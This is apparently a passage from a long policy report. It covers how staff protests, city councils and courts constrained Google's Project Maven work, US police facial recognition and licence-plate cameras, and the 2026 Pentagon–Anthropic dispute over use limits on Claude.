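The argument that the protest changed only Google rests on what happened to Maven afterwards. The Pentagon found other suppliers, with Palantir gaining the most, and Maven became the Pentagon's main targeting tool. Nobody has produced evidence that Google's exit delayed a deployment. The programme also moved from Google, where engineers had doubts, to Palantir, whose engineers had chosen military work, so fewer people inside it were likely to object.

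Others argue that the protest slowed and shaped the whole market for military AI. Google stayed out of large Pentagon contracts for about four years, while it led much of the research on machine learning. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI. An advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had drafted them partly with sceptical engineers in mind. The idea that an AI company should publish limits on military use also spread, and Anthropic later held to two such limits at considerable cost.

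There is modest evidence of an effect on the market. The Pentagon's principles describe how it should build and test AI but do not forbid any use. The department also seems to have learned from 2018. It has insisted on contracts that allow any lawful use and has signed with eight companies, so no single company's employees can repeat what Google's did. This motive is inferred, but the contracts would have the same effect whatever officials intended.

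### The four questions

Nobody polled the public about Maven before Google's decision. The evidence of how strongly employees felt is much better, because some gave up well-paid jobs and thousands signed a demand that their managers could read.

Google's executives decided whether the company would take military work. In 2018, they risked losing engineers and some of the company's reputation if they took it, and Pentagon officials risked losing one subcontractor if they didn't. In 2026, most of the risk to Google came from refusing, because the government had shown it would punish companies that did.

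Google never went back to the Maven contract after deciding not to renew it, but it deleted its published pledge after six years and eight months. Even before then, the pledge had not prevented the company from selling cloud services to armed forces.

Staff protest did constrain Google in 2018, when it decided not to renew its Project Maven contract. The strongest rival explanation is that the contract, worth about $9 million, meant little to a company with revenue of more than $110 billion, so giving it up was an inexpensive way to calm the staff. However, leaked emails showed that Google's sales team expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, and the managers who had sought the contract were unlikely to drop it unprompted. The protest did not stop the Pentagon from using AI to analyze drone footage, because it could buy the same software elsewhere.

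## Police facial recognition and licence-plate cameras

In American cities, the people whom police cameras record can attend the meeting where the council votes on the contract. Since 2019 residents have used these meetings to oppose facial recognition software and roadside cameras that read licence plates. They have won more often than campaigners against armed drones or autonomous weapons, though some of their victories lasted only a year or two.

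### Searching a photo and scanning a crowd

Facial recognition software reduces a face to a set of numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for other faces. In a photo search, police compare a picture of someone, such as a still from a shop's security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photographs. The software returns the closest matches, and a detective decides whether to pursue any of them. In live scanning, cameras check everybody who walks past against a watch list, and officers get an alert within seconds when a face seems to match.

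In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) says American police almost always use photo search. He works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the technology. He points out that if a live network keeps its recordings, police can also reconstruct where someone went over the past month and whom they met.

Live facial recognition can flag many innocent people even when its error rate is low. If the software wrongly matched one passer-by in a thousand on a street that 50,000 people use in a day, it would send officers after about 50 innocent people, perhaps to find a handful of wanted ones. Police can require a closer match before the system raises an alert, but it then misses more of the people on the watchlist. A photo search compares one face with millions in a database. If the culprit is not in the database,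 the software may still return the people who look most like him.

### Error rates and wrongful arrests

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Campaigners often cited the result, although guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect. That July the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had accepted weaker matches than the company recommended to police.

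The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a much larger test in December 2019. Many of the 189 algorithms it examined falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A commentary in The Crime Report pointed out that the most accurate algorithms showed no significant demographic bias.

Police have arrested innocent people after facial recognition errors. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. According to *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025), he was the first person known to have been jailed because of a facial recognition error. In 2023, the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the picture was not pregnant.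 New York police later arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the culprit and had been twelve miles away at the time of the crime (Jones, 2026, *The Face of Criminality*). In all three cases, police put the software's match in a photo line-up and a witness picked it.

By January 2025, The Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches. The real number is probably higher, because police usually don't disclose that they used the software. In 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams over one such arrest, and its officers must now find evidence other than a facial recognition match before putting someone in a line-up.

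The software has become much more accurate since the campaign began. In NIST's searches of a database of 12 million people, the best algorithm missed the right face 4 per cent of the time in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018, and the leading ones have improved since. Those figures come from clear mugshots, and stills from shop cameras are often much less clear. Some products also remain inaccurate. In December 2025 the British government released tests of the program that police used to search the national database. At one setting it returned false matches for 0.04 per cent of white faces, 4 per cent of Asian faces and 5.5 per cent of Black faces.

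Better software weakened the case for bans. Newer studies had eased lawmakers' reservations by 2022, according to *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. However, one federal agency still found that major tools failed disproportionately on African Americans. The experiments on autonomous weapons suggested that arguments based on accidents would also weaken once the machines improved.

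### The bans of 2019 to 2021

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. According to Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, the city had begun to re-examine its surveillance after police wrongly detained Denise Green, a driver whose car a licence-plate reader had mistaken for a stolen one. Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?* reports that six more cities in California and Massachusetts had followed by the end of the year, and Boston, Cambridge and Springfield by the summer of 2020.

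Many of these councils acted after reporters or lawsuits had revealed that police were using software they had denied using. The protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 then put policing at the top of many councils' agendas. That September, Portland, Oregon, passed the broadest ban, which covered shops and restaurants as well as the police. Amazon, which had never lobbied the city before, spent $12,000 opposing it.

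The protests also affected the suppliers. On 8 June 2020 IBM told Congress that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year, a pause it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it, and Congress has not passed one.

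The three announcements had little effect on what police could buy, because forces mostly bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which kept selling. IBM's withdrawal was also limited, since in 2023 it agreed to build a biometric matching system for the British Home Office. As with Google and Project Maven, well-known companies gave up a small line of business that others were willing to take on.

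About 18 US cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020 and five more did so in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. States mostly preferred limits to bans. Laperruque counts 15 states with some restriction by the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022, though two of them regulate only its use with body cameras. Montana and Utah require a warrant in most cases, and he thinks this should be the model elsewhere. Police can usually get a warrant with a photograph of someone committing a crime, but not with a photograph of a protester.

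### Reversals in New Orleans, Virginia and California

New Orleans banned facial recognition software in December 2020, a month after the news site The Lens revealed that police were using it despite years of denials. The city recorded 67 per cent more homicides in the two years to spring 2022 than in the two years before, and the police superintendent asked for the ban's repeal. That July the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition when investigating violent crime, Police Magazine (2022) reported. The mayor, business groups and civic groups supported the change. Councillors had wanted a judge to approve each search, but dropped the idea when the judges objected, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

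Virginia reversed itself even faster. Its legislature barred local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again from July 2022. Officers may use only software that scores at least 98 per cent in a NIST test, may not scan people live, and may not treat a match as sufficient grounds for a warrant. Lobbyists had little chance to influence the ban but came prepared for the second bill. Lashrecse Aird, the legislator behind the ban, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

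California's ban on facial recognition with body cameras expired in January 2023 because state senators had written an end date into it, and news reports about shop robberies in 2022 had made it hard to pass an extension. In March 2024, in a rare direct vote on police technology, voters in San Francisco, the city that had started the bans, approved Proposition E, which loosened the city's surveillance rules. Biometric Update's *Voters likely pass facial recognition freedoms for police in San Francisco* described the measure as significant deregulation.

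### How police got around the bans

Most of the bans prohibit city police from owning or running the software, but officers soon found others who could run it for them. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of the laws, and officials in six of the cities said police could still use results from other agencies or private businesses. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councillor, voted for his city's ban but complained that it did "not stop facial recognition".

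San Francisco police sent out a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun, and a regional intelligence centre replied with a name it had found using facial recognition. City officials said the city's ban on facial recognition covered such help, and the police said they would no longer use it. The Washington Post found in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since 2019, and that officers in Austin had also made such requests. None of the San Francisco requests produced a match, so the ban probably reduced use there a good deal.

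The most serious evasion occurred in New Orleans. The city relaxed its ban in 2022, but the new rules still forbade police to use facial recognition as a surveillance tool. Officers nevertheless received live alerts for two years from Project NOLA, a private network run by a former police officer. It has about 5,000 cameras, only some of which can recognise faces. The alerts played a part in dozens of arrests before the Washington Post exposed the system in May 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that New Orleans was the first American city known to have a live facial recognition network.

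The police superintendent suspended the alerts, and a councillor who was running for mayor proposed to legalise them. The councillor withdrew the proposal in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The alerts were still off that December, but Project NOLA had reopened its network to the police, as Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police* reported. Emails that a researcher obtained show officers sending Project NOLA photographs of suspects as late as November 2025. Stanley infers that they still do, though he admits he has no proof.

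### Which bans still stand

EFF lists 17 local bans on facial recognition, and all but the one in New Orleans appear to remain in place in 2026. The list includes San Francisco, Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis, Pittsburgh, Madison, King County in Washington state, and the Portlands in Oregon and Maine. In 2024 the ACLU of Maryland counted more than twenty bans by including Austin and the state of Vermont, which has allowed the technology in investigations of child sex crimes since 2021. The bans cover few of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, though several are in large cities.

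Milwaukee's police department banned facial recognition in February 2026. It had borrowed other agencies' software for two or three years without a written policy, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin, and wanted to acquire its own. More than 60 residents attended a hearing of the city's Fire and Police Commission, according to *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026), and the department announced the ban the next day. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (WUWM, 2026) reports that the department still thought the technology useful but said that "public trust is far more valuable". This is one of the clearest cases of public opinion constraining American police, but the ban is a chief's directive, which a later chief can withdraw.

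Live scanning has spread very little in the United States, even where no law forbids it. Stanley says Chicago and Detroit bought live systems but never turned them on after realising how much opposition they would arouse. A rival explanation is that early versions did not work. Police in Tampa tried live scanning in 2001, and according to their logs it did not identify a single person on their list.

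### The European Union and Britain

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has forbidden police to use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

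A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, or within 24 hours in an emergency, and a country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions, but national governments insisted on them. The Act allows photo searches under looser conditions and does not apply to national security. It bans building face databases by mass-collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did for its product.

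Britain, by contrast, has expanded police use of facial recognition. South Wales Police began live scanning in 2017. An appeal court ruled in 2020 that the force had used it unlawfully, partly because its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police rewrote their policies and carried on. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces, which helped it make 962 arrests. It reported ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50, so that every force in England and Wales could use them.

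No act of Parliament specifically governs police facial recognition, and in December 2025 ministers began a consultation on writing one. The surveys found broad British support for using the technology in criminal investigations, so its expansion does not go against public opinion. Labour and the Conservatives both favour the expansion, so voters who oppose it have to look to smaller parties.

### Immigration agents and face-scanning apps

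In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone in the street, and the app compares the face with government photographs, including those border officers take of travellers. Technically this is a photo search, but the agent takes the photo on the spot, and the person may not be suspected of anything. According to an internal document that 404 Media published that autumn, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. When Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, they said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

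City bans do not bind federal agents. Opponents in Congress have introduced bills, including one that Senator Edward Markey announced in September 2026 (EPIC, *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*). But their party was in the minority, and ICE could keep the app without a new vote. Residents could, however, cut off the data that their own police might share. Milwaukee's police department mentioned "national circumstances" in its statement, and fear of immigration raids played an even larger part in turning people against licence-plate cameras.

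### Licence-plate cameras and the revolt against Flock

An automated licence-plate reader photographs every passing vehicle and records the plate, the time and the place. Newer models also use AI to note make, colour and other details, so police can search, for example, for a red pickup with a roof rack. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, leases these cameras to police departments and lets them search one another's records. Gioino (2026) reports in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, put the network at more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, scanning over 20 billion vehicles a month.

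Police value licence-plate cameras. The cameras helped to find the body of the man suspected of the Brown University shooting, according to Michigan Public (2026). Flock, which makes such cameras, says they helped to close about a million investigations in a year.

Opposition to licence-plate cameras grew in 2025 after 404 Media and local reporters showed that ICE was getting data from them through Flock's national network. A town that had never agreed to help with deportations could find that police elsewhere had searched its records for that purpose. In August 2026 the Washington Post found more than 50 officers who had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, in some cases to follow former partners.

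Counts of cancelled contracts come from campaign groups, which use different criteria. Ban Flock Cameras recorded 82 terminated Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, Common Dreams reports. Secure Justice, which also counts suspensions and non-renewals, had recorded 214 by the end of August, 90 of them in that month, according to *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (Jacobs, 2026). The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over the cameras, lists 284 local governments that ended contracts with any supplier between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. Its list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier, so it is the best measure of outright withdrawal.

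Flock said in August that new partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. Applied to the 165 cancellations that Secure Justice had counted for the year, that ratio would imply about 1,650 new customers, a large number for a company that serves just over 5,000 communities. Flock may have left out contracts that cities ended early, which make up most of the recent entries on the Institute for Justice's list. Even so, the great majority of its customers have stayed.

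### Denver's vote and the companies' response

In May 2025 Denver's council voted 12 to 0 against extending the contract for 111 Flock cameras, after Mayor Mike Johnston withdrew his support. The cameras stayed in place, and Axios reported in *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025) that Johnston's office planned to extend the existing pilot and set up a task force. In the following months residents learned that police elsewhere had searched Denver's data on behalf of ICE. In February 2026 Johnston announced that the city would drop Flock and hire Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras.

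Denver's council debated a contract with Axon on 31 March, the day its Flock contract ended. The Axon contract offered 50 cameras for one year at $150,000 and required outside agencies to send data requests to the city attorney. Sarah Parady, a councillor, wanted an ordinance first, because otherwise the mayor and the police could decide on any expansion. She thought the council had made that mistake with Flock. Kevin Flynn answered that a contract gave the city stronger remedies than an ordinance would. Shontel Lewis objected that Axon also worked for the Department of Homeland Security. The council president broke a tie, and the contract passed by 7 votes to 6, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026).

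Residents who wanted the cameras removed lost that vote, but almost a year of argument had cut the number of cameras by more than half and led to limits on who could see the data. Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026) reports that Flock said it hoped to work with the city again.

Elsewhere Flock has defended its cameras and changed its rules. In August 2026 it cut its standard data retention period from 30 days to seven, and it now requires officers to enter a case code before they search. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has called for compromise. When vandals began sawing down cameras, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), he said that people with concerns should take them to their city council. A great many people had already done so by then.

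Flock also lost a partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. In October 2025 Ring announced a link that would have let police who use Flock's software ask Ring owners for video. In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement in which a network of neighbours' cameras was used to find a lost dog, and many viewers found it sinister. Days later the companies cancelled the link, saying it would take more time and money than they had expected. That may be true, but given the timing, Ring was probably worried about its customers, who can cancel a subscription more easily than a city can leave a contract.

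### Why local opposition succeeds more often

The usual explanation, that councillors are close to voters, is only partly right, because sheriffs, mayors and police chiefs ended many of the contracts without a vote, and two governors also acted against the cameras. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Three days later Florida's transport department, whose governor had attacked the cameras as a "digital AI surveillance state", banned all plate readers from state highways.

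These officials could act alone and had little to lose by doing so. Tempe, Arizona, gave up an $80,000 camera contract. Its monthly audits had found no misuse and the mayor said the cameras had helped the police, but he thought the risk of misuse was too great. Cave Creek, a more conservative town nearby, ended its contract three hours later. People on the left feared immigration raids and people on the right feared government tracking, so politicians could oppose the cameras without offending their own side.

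A camera contract also ends unless somebody renews it, so opponents need to win only one vote or persuade one police chief to let it expire. If they lose, they can try again in a year or two. ICE, by contrast, can keep using its app unless Congress passes a bill and the president signs it. Hawley opened an investigation into Flock on the day Tempe and Cave Creek withdrew, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation, but neither had the power to shut the cameras down.

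British police run a national plate-reading system that collects tens of millions of records a day and keeps them for up to a year, compared with seven days for Flock. The system has met nothing like the American revolt. Different attitudes to the police surely contribute, but so does the fact that no council votes on renewing it, which leaves the public without a regular occasion to object.

Withdrawals can also spread. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the cameras had become "less useful" once neighbouring governments stopped using them. Each departure makes a shared network less useful to the remaining members, so a local decision can weaken a national system that Congress has left alone.

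### Whether crime or new suppliers undo the bans

Rising crime clearly helped to reverse the bans in New Orleans and Virginia. But crime rose in most of the country in 2020 and 2021, and San Francisco, Boston, Minneapolis and Pittsburgh all kept their bans. Reversal seems to have also needed an organised push, from a police chief and a mayor in New Orleans and from industry lobbyists in Virginia. Opposition to Flock's cameras has not yet been tested by rising crime. Murders have fallen sharply across the United States since 2022, so officials have been giving up the cameras while voters are less afraid.

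Some cities that drop Flock's licence-plate cameras replace them with another company's, which undoes part of what opponents achieved. *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers*, from 404 Media, reports that several cities have done this. Axon's cameras fit on existing street lamps, where residents are less likely to notice them. Other councils have blocked or restricted replacements. Englewood, next to Denver, cancelled Flock and rejected Axon in the same month. Albany, in California, voted against Motorola's cameras three days before its Flock contract ran out, and El Paso shut down 150 cameras and forbade officials to install any more without the council's approval. Changing company can resolve a city's objection to one company's data-sharing, but not an objection to keeping a record of everyone's movements.

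### The four questions

Surveys show that most people accept facial recognition for finding serious criminals but are far more wary of its use at protests. The opponents were a minority with strong views. Their behaviour is better evidence of this than any poll, since they sat through council meetings for months and a few illegally destroyed cameras. San Francisco's vote on Proposition E shows that the rest of the electorate may feel differently.

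Councillors, mayors, sheriffs and police chiefs made most of the decisions. They risked losing votes, and the chiefs also risked losing the cooperation of residents, whom they need as witnesses. Many of them said publicly that trust mattered more than the technology. Federal immigration officials answered to a president who had promised mass deportations, and Milwaukee residents had no such leverage over them.

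New Orleans kept its ban on police facial recognition for nineteen months, and Virginia kept its ban for one year. Most of the other city bans have lasted five years or more, although officers have found ways around some of them. Nearly all the cancellations of plate-reader contracts happened in 2025 or 2026, so it is too early to say whether they will last through a rise in crime.

The most common alternative explanation for the cancelled contracts is money. A Minnesota county called its cameras "easy money to cut", and Plano, Texas, switched its cameras off when state funding stopped. Los Angeles police left Flock mainly over who would own the data, and they are still negotiating. These motives account for some entries on the Institute for Justice's list, but residents' objections or fears of misuse appear in far more, and budgets alone would not explain why 90 places gave up the same product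 in one month. For facial recognition, the alternative explanation is that early software was unreliable. That fits the bans of 2019 and 2020 well, but not Milwaukee, where the police gave up a tool they believed worked.

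## The Pentagon's 2026 contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the supplier wanted limits on how its AI was used, and the customer had ways to punish it. A city buying cameras is in a different position because it is the customer and can let the contract lapse if it dislikes the terms. The dispute became public in early 2026 and led to two lawsuits, so emails, memos and sworn statements document much of it.

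### The "any lawful use" order and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon announced contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic also received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

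Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for defence users, letting them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means or see directly how the military used the model. The limits were contractual, so the company had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

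In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

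American law partly permits both uses that Anthropic prohibited. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Federal agencies have also bought Americans' location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore agrees to these practices, and to anything that a later Congress or government lawyer permits.

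### The ultimatum and the supply-chain label

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes the emails as consistently respectful. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Newspapers also reported on the dispute, citing unnamed sources.

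On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. By an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and defence contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Anthropic was essential to it.

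On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

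The Pentagon had to turn these posts into legal decisions. On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal determination under two laws that allow officials to exclude a supplier whose products might be used to spy on or sabotage government systems. Congress had passed the older law to guard against attacks on military networks. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

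The Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing finance regulator, all civilian agencies, stopped using Claude within days of Trump's order. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the label meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

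### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government mainly argued that control of the military should be democratic. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In April Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control of the military belonged to the commander-in-chief and "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. On this view, voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but cannot remove the head of a software company. If every supplier attached its own rules, a commander would also have to check several companies' terms before acting.

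Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon could phone the company to request an exception to one of its limits. He argued that a commander could hardly wait for an answer during an attack. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. News reports that Anthropic gave to the court identified the operation as the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software.

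Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the deadline that the company had no objection to the one in question. He defended the limit on killing without supervision by saying that Claude was not reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that legality was too weak a test, because AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

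A supplier's contract limits don't give it control over the army if the army can buy the same thing elsewhere, and Hegseth himself had said that there were many other vendors. His complaint was stronger in the short run, because Claude was reportedly the only model of its kind on the military's classified networks until early 2026, and replacing it would take months. The appeal to democracy was also incomplete, because voters had elected Trump, but neither they nor Congress had ever decided whether the military should use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk, a question Hegseth had settled for every supplier with a memo.

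A Pentagon spokesman said during the dispute that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two limits Anthropic wanted would not have blocked anything the Pentagon planned to do, and officials were fighting over who sets the rules. Anthropic still had reason to insist on the limits, because the Pentagon's plans could change and a contract would last longer than a spokesman's assurance.

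Both sides could accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could also cut the company off from the rest of the government and its private customers.

### The ruling for Anthropic in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws require challenges to be filed in different courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the label under the older law. She made her decision final on 27 August.

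Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Her strongest evidence was what the officials had written. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and its "arrogance" in the posts that announced the penalties. On 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the label, Michael wrote the memo justifying it. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and becoming hostile "through the press".

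The government answered that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a danger, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

The technical case against Anthropic also weakened during the lawsuit. Michael first swore that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that a new version has to pass the Pentagon's own tests. A week later Michael dropped the claim and wrote instead about the risk of tampering with future versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models, except that it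 did not trust Anthropic.

Lin also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond before penalising it, and that the law did not fit the case, because it defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She wrote in her introduction that the "empty invocation of national security" does not entitle the government to punish its critics. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not restore Anthropic's contract. Lin noted several times that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and her ruling does not prevent it from requiring vendors to allow any lawful use.

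### The ruling for the government in Washington

Anthropic challenged the label under the newer law, from 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the label while they considered the case. With the United States at war with Iran, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during the fighting, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of civil-rights cases. As a result, the Pentagon could exclude Claude, but civilian agencies could keep using it. Defence contractors could use it for other customers but not in Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported.

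At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the government's action a "spectacular overreach", but her two colleagues, both Trump appointees, focused on how unpredictable such models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

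The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and does not mention an adversary. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skilful control, which does not require a bad motive. The court noted that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Katsas accepted that the company had noble intentions but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot reach a model already in use, but this did not matter because the Pentagon will always need newer versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training.

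The majority also adopted the government's argument about democracy. Katsas wrote that when a new technology brings competing risks, "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion by deception, since the same sentence lists sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. She did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The CCIA, a trade association, gives a similar warning on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It had filed a brief for Anthropic,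 but its point applies to any firm whose licence limits what a customer may do.

The two rulings conflict on free speech, but Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. Lin concluded that officials punished Anthropic for taking the argument to the public, while the majority in Washington found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term. A company that expects punishment for going public has good reason to negotiate in private, where customers and voters can't influence the outcome.

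Organised opinion overwhelmingly favoured Anthropic in the Washington case. About fifteen groups filed supporting briefs for the main hearing, among them 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting personally. The docket that Clearinghouse reproduces lists one brief for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. The imbalance had little visible effect, as one would expect with federal judges, who hold office for life and are supposed to ignore it.

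### Appeals and replacement suppliers

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government had already appealed against Lin's temporary order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government was expected to challenge her final decision too (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

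Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic by early April, according to the order of 8 April published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In March its chief information officer had given all its branches 180 days to remove Claude, a period that ended in early September. Eight other companies had agreed by May to provide AI for its classified networks, so it had more than enough suppliers before the period ended.

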